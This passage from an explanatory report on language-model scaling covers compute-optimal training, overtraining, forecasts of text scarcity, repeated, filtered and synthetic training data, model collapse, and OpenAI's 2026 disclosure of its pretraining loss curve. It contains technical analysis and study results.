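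The formula predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.080 + 0.076 = 1.974 for the 73-billion-parameter model and 2.000 for Gopher. A compute-optimal model could have reached Gopher's loss with half the compute.

These numbers apply only to DeepMind's text and tokenizer, which is why the K2-Horizon flagship could have a loss of half the "irreducible" 1.817.

### What each improvement costs

If developers always choose the best split of compute between model size and text, the reducible loss (everything above E) is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). Pearce and Song calculate this exponent as −0.178, so using ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving it takes 49 times the compute.

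Each equal reduction in loss therefore takes much more compute than the last. The table applies the refitted formula to three successive reductions of 0.05, each of which lowers the perplexity by about 5%.

| Reducible loss | Compute (FLOP) | Increase over previous row | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.5 × 10^23 | – | 36 billion | 0.7 trillion |
| 0.15 | 7.5 × 10^23 | 5 times | 83 billion | 1.5 trillion |
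| 0.10 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 10 times | 265 billion | 4.6 trillion |
| 0.05 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 49 times | 1.9 trillion | 30 trillion |

The full increase in scale takes about 2,400 times the compute and lowers the loss from 2.02 to 1.87. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the last 0.05 of the reduction improves what the model can do, which the formula doesn't predict. The table is also based on the training method and text quality of 2022, and both have improved a lot since then.

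### Why developers train small models on so much text

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. Most developers also have to run the model afterwards, which takes about two operations per active parameter for every token it produces.

The refitted formula implies that a model half the size of the 73-billion-parameter model above would reach the same loss if trained on 3.4 trillion tokens, 2.5 times as much text. Training would take 26% more compute, but the smaller model would then need half as much compute for each token it processed or generated. These savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.1 trillion tokens of use, which a popular chatbot can get through quickly.

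Researchers call this overtraining, although the model keeps getting better. The term only means that a larger model would have made better use of the training compute. But with these constants, no model under about 11 billion parameters could reach that loss on any amount of text.

Practice in 2026 is very far from the Chinchilla rule. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collects developers' published figures for 257 base models.

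| Model size | Median training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixtures of experts (per active parameter) | 1,640 |

The smallest models have the highest ratios, probably because developers build them to be cheap to run and can afford to train them for a long time.

In some newer uses of models, a system can attempt a problem many times and keep an answer that works. This strengthens the case for smaller models, which can make more attempts for the same money. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, ten independent attempts include at least one success 65% of the time. A single attempt by a model ten times larger with a 50% success rate would be less likely to succeed.

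Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts to the Chinchilla formula and fitted the result to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. For each answer they allowed as much compute as one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model, enough for 70 attempts by a 1-billion-parameter model. Under the new formula, the best models were much smaller and trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The team then trained such models, which beat the Chinchilla-style ones with the same compute per answer, including after some post-training. But the eight tests were easy, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. In real use, something has to pick out the right attempt, which is simple for code with good tests and much harder for legal advice.

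Reinforcement learning is another reason to train a smaller model on more text, because the model has to produce an enormous number of attempts during training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models are overtrained by up to 100 times relative to the Chinchilla optimum, to save compute in both reinforcement learning and deployment.

### Better text or better models

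The formula treats all tokens as equal, but a model learns more from a token in a clear explanation than from one on a spam page. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, and Han tried to find out how much of the progress in pretraining came from better text and how much from better models. At several compute budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP, they trained models by combining publicly documented recipes from 2019 to 2025 (GPT-2 to OLMo 2) with public corpora from the same years (OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb). A recipe consists of the network's design and the algorithm and settings used to train it.

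Losses on different corpora are not comparable, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 raised scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and improvements in models as much as using 3.7 times. The two effects were mostly independent, as adding them together accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, a 2025 model recipe trained on a 2025 corpus needed about one forty-fourth of the compute that the 2019 pair needed to reach the same score.

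This experiment is valuable because few people outside the large laboratories have separated the two causes this clearly. But 10^19 FLOP is about a millionth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The best model for the smaller budget, according to the refitted Chinchilla formula, has about 260 million parameters and is trained on 6 billion tokens.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little. Much of it made large training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory, problems that small runs don't have. They also suspect that clean data matters less for large models, which have spare capacity and may be able to pick out what is useful from a messier corpus. Very strict filtering would also leave so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which tends to give worse results than using a larger, rougher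 corpus. They didn't test synthetic data, which laboratories now use widely.

The experiment also has a bias in the opposite direction. The 2019 corpus already contained about 9 billion tokens, more than the best model at this budget would be trained on. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of later corpora's higher quality but hardly any of the benefit of their larger size, which a frontier model would need.

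A much larger study supports the worry about scale. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering the pages in different ways and nine by having a language model rewrite them, for example as textbook chapters. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. All five constants in the formula changed, often in opposite directions. For instance, filters that made the loss fall faster with more text tended to make it start higher. If cleaner text had the same effect as more text, only the data term would have had to change.

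The best dataset for a small model can be worse than another at a larger scale, so a developer who chooses a corpus based on small experiments may choose the wrong one. The best mix of rewritten and natural text also changed with scale, though mixtures consistently beat either kind alone.

At Llama 3.1's compute budget, the fitted curves put the best ratio of tokens to parameters up to 182 times higher for one dataset than for another. If that is even roughly right, no single ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter, suits every dataset. But Llama 3.1 took about 4,000 times as much compute as the largest run possible within the study's range, and some of the fits look doubtful. The fitted irreducible loss was 0.50 for one filtered dataset and 0.05 after exact duplicates were removed. A loss of 0.05 would mean predicting each token with an average probability of 95%, which is not believable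 for ordinary text. The same curves imply that removing those duplicates, 17% of the text, reduces the compute needed by 99%. Other work also finds that removing duplicates helps, but the size of this reduction is doubtful.

### Predictions beyond the tested range

Scaling laws are meant to predict the loss of models larger than those they were fitted to, and they have been fairly accurate over short distances. Huang and colleagues fitted a version of the formula to models with 60 million to 271 million parameters and predicted the losses of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3%. Hoffmann and colleagues' prediction for Chinchilla succeeded at a much larger scale, although they acknowledge that Chinchilla and Gopher were their only two comparable large runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommended split of compute between model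 size and training text changes little when the analysis is deliberately perturbed.

Predicting the loss itself far outside the fitted range is harder. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on other groups' published training runs. In one set of runs, the typical error was 0.77% inside the fitted range and 2.46% far outside it. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid of model sizes and token counts, the error far outside rose to 9.8%. A formula that lets the penalties for limited model size and limited data interact, instead of just adding them, cut this to 1.6%.

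For a loss of 2, an error of 2.5% is 0.05, which is the change in loss covered by one row of the table above. A forecaster who is off by that much could misjudge the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 5, or even 49.

The choice of training runs matters as much as the choice of formula. If every model in an experiment gets 20 tokens per parameter, size and text always rise together, and the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that such fits predict poorly at other ratios, and that 13 of 24 published experimental designs fail its test for this problem. These errors matter because typical models now train at ratios of several hundred or more. Outsiders often can't check the fits either, since most of the more than 50 papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Li and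 colleagues, 2025) left out details needed to reproduce their results.

Skill is even harder to forecast. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, clear scaling laws exist only for loss on a fixed distribution of data, and Gopher and Chinchilla show that models with similar losses can differ considerably in skill. The refitted formula puts their losses only 1.3% apart, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5%. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

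The formula also assumes that every token is new. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that ended before completing one pass through their corpus, so it can't predict what happens when a developer runs out of new text and has to repeat text.

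## Experiments on training with limited text

How soon developers run out of new text depends on how much people have written. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that amount for Epoch AI and revised the estimate in 2024. They used Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as a proxy for the size of the public web. An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After simulating the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

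Villalobos and colleagues judged from earlier filtering experiments that between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which the team treated as multiplying the stock by up to five. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting each three times gives 306 trillion. After both adjustments, the team put the "effective" stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

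The largest training corpora had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. From this trend and a forecast of compute, the team expected a single training run to use up the stock in 2028, with an 80% chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. These dates assume compute-optimal training. If models are trained on five times as many tokens per parameter, the expected date moves to 2027, and with a hundred times as many, it moves to 2025. The original 2022 version had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The team dropped that prediction after other researchers found that well-filtered web pages can be better training data than collections of books and papers, and that training on repeated text works.

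Developers now overtrain heavily, but no published corpus came close to 300 trillion tokens in 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion, about the same as Llama 3 the year before. Growth by a factor of 2.4 a year would have taken Llama 3's 15 trillion to 86 trillion by 2026, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports 33 trillion and Xiaomi 48 trillion, and such totals can include synthetic and repeated text. From 48 trillion, the same growth rate would reach 300 trillion in about two years. At the slower rate from Llama 3 to Xiaomi's model, a factor of about 1.8 a year, it would take three. The forecast of 2028 therefore still looks reasonable, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may be further along than the companies that publish their totals.

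The least certain number is the share of text worth using. DCLM-Pool, a research dataset containing the text of Common Crawl up to 2023, has 240 trillion tokens (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*). The standard filtered version has 3.8 trillion, and about 80% of it consists of duplicates. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from a deduplicated copy with 769 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the raw text. The largest training runs passed that amount years ago, but they have used a small part of the raw text.

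### Repeating the same text

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for four epochs on the same text worked almost as well as training once on four times as much text. After about 40 epochs, further repetition added very little. They described this by replacing the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller, effective number:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

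U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. If R* is 15, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, 16 are worth 10.5, and 40 are worth 14.9, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 epochs of new text. For small numbers of epochs, the formula has also held at a larger scale. Yang's team trained one model on 400 billion unique tokens and another for two epochs on 200 billion, and the two performed almost identically.

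In this formula, another epoch always helps at least a little. In practice, a network that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text goes up. This is called overfitting, and larger models do it sooner. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for it to the Chinchilla formula. The simplest version is

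L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1+R)]^β + P × R × N/U

P is a new fitted constant. The third term counts a repeated token as equal to a new one, and the last term adds a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. The team trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The version that matched the results best has four fitted constants, and in it each additional epoch does more damage than the one before.

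The researchers then asked each formula how to spend a compute budget on 500 million unique tokens, and trained the model it recommended.

| Compute (FLOP) | Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| 1 × 10^19 | Muennighoff | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| 1 × 10^19 | Lovelace | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
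| 2 × 10^19 | Muennighoff | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Lovelace | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

A developer who followed either of the older formulas would have paid for twice the compute and got a worse model. Under the new formula, the extra compute goes into a larger model trained for fewer epochs. Muennighoff's team had recommended smaller models and more epochs, which Lovelace and colleagues attribute to a choice in the earlier analysis.

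Xu, Wu and colleagues found another problem with the Chinchilla formula in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). The formula adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited text, so it predicts that cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million will raise the loss by the same amount for every model. In their experiments, which went up to 1.4 billion parameters, the loss rose more for larger models. They proposed a formula called SoftQ, in which the two limits interact, and it fitted their results much better. SoftQ is based on the theory that networks learn discrete skills.

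All of these models were dense, meaning every parameter is active for every token. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which seem to tolerate less repetition because each expert is trained on only a fraction of the tokens. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), Tramel, a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA, puts the limit at about four epochs for dense models and two for mixtures of experts, though the second number comes from practitioners' experience. Developers also rarely repeat all their data equally. For example, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists a separate number of epochs for each source.

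### Filtered text or more text

A developer who is short of text can also accept lower-quality text. Mohri's team tested the extreme case of no filtering. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of several sizes on each until further training stopped helping. The loosest filter kept half the sample and the strictest kept 2.1%.

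The unfiltered text gave the worst results with a small compute budget and the best with a large one. Every model with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on it than on any filtered version. The test text came from cleaned web pages, educational pages and synthetic documents, so this advantage didn't come just from being better at predicting junk. A model with 15 million parameters trained on the unfiltered text still did worse than with four of the five filters, even after 100 billion tokens.

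The comparison puts the strictest filter at somewhat of a disadvantage because it left only about 14 million tokens, which training had to repeat a very large number of times. A developer who starts with the whole web would still have trillions of tokens after applying the same filter.

The team also took extra pages, shuffled the words on each, and mixed in up to eight times as much of this junk as normal text. Adding up to four times as much junk as normal text lowered the final loss of a 330-million-parameter model, though only after a lot of training. A shuffled page about Paris still contains "France" and "capital", so a model can learn that the words belong together. Text made of random letters did little harm to large models, which probably learn to recognise it and treat it separately. False statements that look like good text would be more harmful, since a model that often reads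 that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that. The researchers searched for pages on four exam subjects and found at least ten times as many that supported the right answer as contradicted it.

The compute needed for unfiltered text to give better results than filtered text grows quickly with the size of the corpus. A model with a billion parameters needed about one epoch on the sample of 670 million tokens, but ten epochs on a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens would outperform training on text selected by one common filter at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they know of, and the estimate extrapolates from a corpus 24,000 times smaller. With the compute now available, filtering clearly helps. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models on 172 billion tokens and got significantly better results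 on eight tasks with filtered text than with a random selection.

### Fixed text and unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get if its developer has very little text but unlimited compute. They point out that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by only 3%. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text (about 150 million words), close in size to the child-sized corpora other researchers train on.

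Kim and colleagues began with the standard approach of adding epochs and parameters. A model with 300 million parameters did best after eight epochs and then began to overfit. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75, and more compute could not improve it. Muennighoff's formula doesn't account for overfitting, and Kim and colleagues note that Muennighoff's team left out most of its overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

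The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation (a method for discouraging overfitting). Weight decay shrinks every parameter towards zero at each step. A parameter stays large only if many different passages keep pushing it up, so a quirk of one memorised page can't keep it large. At a learning rate of 0.001, the usual setting of 0.1 shrinks each parameter by 0.01% per step, while the best setting for the largest models, 3.2, shrinks it by 0.32%. With that change, larger models again did better than smaller ones, even at 140 times the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends for so little text. The losses followed the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions, so an infinitely large model should reach 3.43.

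Next, the team trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. The models differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the text, but this was enough for them to make different mistakes. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.1, the ensemble uses their geometric mean, 0.2, and rescales all the probabilities so they add up to one. Three 300-million-parameter models together had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of any size. Large ensembles did best when each member trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, so that each overfitted slightly in its own way.

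The team calculated how many tokens the standard approach would need to reach the same loss, to show how much text these gains save.

| Method | Largest system trained | Saving with that system | Predicted saving at unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | One model of 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | Five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

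The headline saving of 5.17 times is for an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models. The team estimated that ensemble's loss, 3.17, by fitting curves to the end points of other fitted curves. The saving of 3.75 times is more trustworthy because it comes from models that exist.

An ensemble of five models also takes five times as much compute to run. To avoid this, the researchers used distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger system. They had an ensemble of eight models generate text without any prompt, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model with 300 million parameters on the mixture. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the new model's was 3.36, while the best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the ordinary model with an eighth of the ensemble's parameters.

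A single 300-million-parameter model could also teach a new model of the same design. The student did better than its teacher and roughly matched the 3.43 limit, even though neither was trained on any other human text. One theory is that the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random starting point, making it a kind of two-model ensemble.

The improvements carried over to three simple question-answering tests, on which the best ensemble scored 9% higher than the best model without strong regularisation. The team had not looked at these tests while choosing its methods. It also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. The team reports this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data.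 But some of the reduction must come from better tuning, because the single model used another group's settings, and smaller batches alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

The ensemble is a much better model than a Chinchilla-style model trained on the same text, but it used roughly 11,000 times the compute. By the usual rule, training the five large models for 16 epochs each takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. A Chinchilla-style model for 200 million tokens would have 10 million parameters and take about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP.

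Kim's team repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and found at least fivefold savings at each size. The fitted curves suggest that the saving would stay about the same with more text. But the largest of these corpora is about one twenty-thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and no one has published a test near that scale.

Other teams have confirmed that weight decay matters. Lovelace's group found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Xu and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. With 100 million tokens and ordinary weight decay, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for a next-token model. With strong weight decay the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of diffusion's apparent advantage on scarce text had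 come from regularising the next-token model poorly.

When Xu's team also trained next-token models on copies of the text with some tokens hidden, the largest model's loss fell slightly, from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that training on about 1.3 times as much text would have given the same improvement. After strong weight decay, the remaining techniques seem to bring smaller gains.

### Making new text from old

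Synthetic data often helps because a stronger model wrote it and passes on some of what it learned from its own training text. *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes generating data with stronger open models as well as the company's own models. Results from such data are little evidence of what a developer could do once everyone had run out of new human-written text. Yang's team avoided this problem with Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, which uses no outside model.

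The method uses relationships between documents, such as a film review and the book the film is based on. Ordinary pretraining treats every document as separate. The team first trained a model in the usual way and used a search program to find pairs of similar documents. They then trained the model further to write the second document of each pair when given the first. Finally, they gave it documents from the corpus, had it write a related one for each, and trained a new model on the real and synthetic text together.

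The synthetic text stays on the topic of the real page but changes the facts. For example, one real page was a review of San Diego coffeehouses that praised Caffe Calabria and complained that the baristas at Café Lestat couldn't make a good espresso. From this page, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines and coffee beans, and a city-guide article that called Café Lestat a stand-out.

Yang and colleagues compared three ways to use the same amount of compute: repeating a small corpus 20 times, mixing that corpus with synthetic text, and training on far more real text. The table gives average scores on six question-answering tests.

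| Model and training budget | Small corpus | Repetition | With synthetic text | More real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion tokens | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion tokens | 58.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Synthetic text gave 42%, 48% and 58% of the gain from more real text. These experiments are large for this field, and they suggest that ordinary pretraining does not extract all the useful information in a corpus. The percentages for the larger budgets are uncertain because the gaps are only one or two points, and synthetic text beat real text on some tests. Synthetic text compares less well with real text on perplexity, which is a less noisy measure. On held-out web text, it gave the smaller model with the trillion-token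 budget only a sixth of the improvement that more real text would have given.

An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smallest experiment and 8.7% at the larger scale, compared with 1.8% of real ones. The writer model made fewer mistakes in the larger experiment because it had seen more text. Developers with very little text, who most need this method, would therefore get the least accurate documents from it.

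Rephrasing web pages, which changes the wording and keeps the facts, is simpler and more common. Tramel describes a study of over 1,000 models by Feiyang Kang and colleagues, in which a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text made training 5 to 10 times faster. Purely synthetic text was no better than ordinary web text. Rephrasing also takes fairly little compute. Tramel estimates that generating 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 15% as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens. Varying the wording seems to help more than repeating it. The Kimi team found that training once on each of ten different rephrasings worked at least as well as training ten times on one rephrasing.

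### When models degrade on their own output

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when each generation trains on the output of the one before, an effect called model collapse. The models' text becomes more uniform, and rare words and ideas disappear first.

When each model trains only on text written by the previous one, every generation loses some more rare material, and later generations can't recover it. Suppose a word makes up one in a million tokens, and a perfect model writes a million tokens for its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word won't appear at all. If it doesn't, the successor never learns the word, and neither does any later generation.

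Collapse depends on discarding the human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse when developers kept the original text and added the synthetic text to it. Rare words then stay in the corpus, however many generations follow. Kim's self-taught model also trained on a mixture of real and generated tokens, which the team considers crucial to its success.

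The kind of synthetic text also matters. In Kang's study, rephrased web pages caused no degradation, but textbook-style documents did when they made up a large share of the corpus. A rephrased page takes its topic and facts from something a person wrote, while a model that generates textbooks from scratch tends to return to the subjects it learned best. It also helps to check generated text where possible, so that developers can discard programs that fail and proofs that are invalid.

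Model collapse isn't a reason to avoid synthetic data, and developers who mix it with human text have had good results. A harder problem is that the web is filling up with generated text. By 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day. Developers who collect new pages can no longer be sure that people wrote them, which makes archives from before 2023 more valuable.

### How far compute can replace text

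A developer who has run out of text can still train a larger model without any new methods. At the compute-optimal split, the Chinchilla formula attributes about half of the reducible loss to limited model size and half to limited text. An infinitely large model would remove the first half, but extra parameters could not reduce the second. With unlimited fresh text, the same improvement would take about 50 times the original compute, or about 100 times by Epoch AI's calculation. In practice, the gains from adding parameters could stop sooner because large models overfit, or later with better regularisation.

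The other methods get more from each token, but demand for text has been growing exponentially. If corpora keep growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, cutting the text needed to a fifth would delay the shortage by less than two years. Adding all private messages and closed social media posts, which developers mostly can't use legally, would delay it by about a year and a half. Hiring people to write wouldn't solve the problem either. Villalobos's team calculates that ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

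Extra compute can therefore probably substitute for having several times as much human text, but there is no evidence that it can substitute for having a thousand times as much. The savings from separate experiments may also overlap, since ensembles, distillation and synthetic documents all work partly by getting more out of the same pages. These methods are most useful for learning patterns that the corpus already contains, such as grammar, styles of argument and methods of calculation. They can do much less for facts. For example, rephrasing a page that gives California's electricity output for 2019 does not supply the figure for 2020.

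## Pretraining progress measured in frontier models

By the end of 2024, worries about running out of text had grown into a claim that pretraining had already stalled. Outsiders couldn't check this because the companies with the largest models kept their losses secret. In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published theirs. OpenAI's loss had barely moved between 2023 and the end of 2025, which confirmed the stall there, but it then began to fall quickly.

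### The claim that pretraining had stalled

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long one of the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later, at the NeurIPS conference, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that chips and algorithms keep improving but that the supply of training text is limited, like fossil fuel, because "we have but one internet". He expected progress to come from agents, synthetic data and models that compute for longer before they answer.

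GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to prove him right. It was the company's largest model so far, and Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that its pretraining used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o at the time, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned that the model wouldn't "crush benchmarks". Far cheaper models that OpenAI had trained to reason step by step beat it at mathematics. Karpathy asked people online to compare GPT-4.5's answers to five prompts with GPT-4's, and they preferred GPT-4's on four. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that July.

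In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey with 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey didn't measure whether pretraining has stalled, though people often cite it as evidence that it has. A respondent could expect the loss to keep falling for years and still doubt that a very low loss amounts to general intelligence. "Current approaches" could also include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Most of the respondents had never seen a leading company's loss curve.

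Raschka held throughout 2025 that pretraining was still improving and had merely become boring, while reinforcement learning got the attention.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, to support a proposal that companies agree on common limits. Labs rarely release such numbers, which competitors can use to see where they stand. OpenAI measured every model on the same text, a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The values below come from a news site's summary, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the conversions follow from the definition of loss.

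| Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the actual token | Where OpenAI places it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.80 | 2.23 | 45% | Recent models are below this |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" |

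The rise from 40% to 47% reflects a larger improvement on the tokens that are hard to predict. A large part of any program is easy, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, and even a weak model gets those tokens right. If four fifths of the tokens are so easy that they add nothing to the loss, the remaining fifth accounts for all of it, and the average probability of a hard token doubles, from 1.1% to 2.2%. The gains also multiply over the length of a text, so a typical passage of 100 tokens is about three million times as probable under the model with a loss of 0.76 as under GPT-4.

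*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, fits the figures with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the later rate, compared with more than three years at the earlier one.

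The first line makes the early years look steadier than they were. It falls by about 0.07 in total between 2022 and early 2026, but the loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The loss then barely changed until it began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

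The exception is GPT-4.5, whose loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later. GPT-4.5 was very good at predicting text, even though people cited it as proof that pretraining had stopped improving with scale. It disappointed because it was expensive and because buyers compared it with reasoning models. OpenAI could lower the loss by scaling up in 2025, but apparently not at a price many customers would pay.

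### Could the break be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. One possible cause is the tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 entries, and GPT-4o switched to one of about 200,000, which cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for a piece of code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, its models improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the curve shows, perhaps by as much as two years of the fitted trend. However, the change of tokenizer in 2024 can't explain the fall that began in 2026.

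Ord also objected to testing on code. Developers have put more and more code into training, so a model could improve a lot at predicting code while hardly improving at predicting other text. Ivanov checked this on open-weight models with nine datasets, grouped into web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. Losses on the three groups were closely correlated, so testing on code rather than other text makes little difference for those models. OpenAI's models could be different, though there is no particular reason to expect it.

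The date of the test text may also be a problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were scored on OpenAI's current test set. If much of that code is recent, it uses libraries that didn't exist when the older models trained, which would make those models look worse than they were. Ivanov avoided this problem by using only text written after every model in the study had finished training. Still, an effect like this should build up gradually rather than appear suddenly in one February.

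OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. This matters less because every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample shifts all the losses in the same direction. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact. None of the problems behind these objections can easily produce a break on its own, but they do make the size of the break uncertain.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

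The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had put off scaling and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, treats this as the default hypothesis. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, the company had a new model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research coming together at once. The two lines meet at almost exactly that point. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for at least one more big run.

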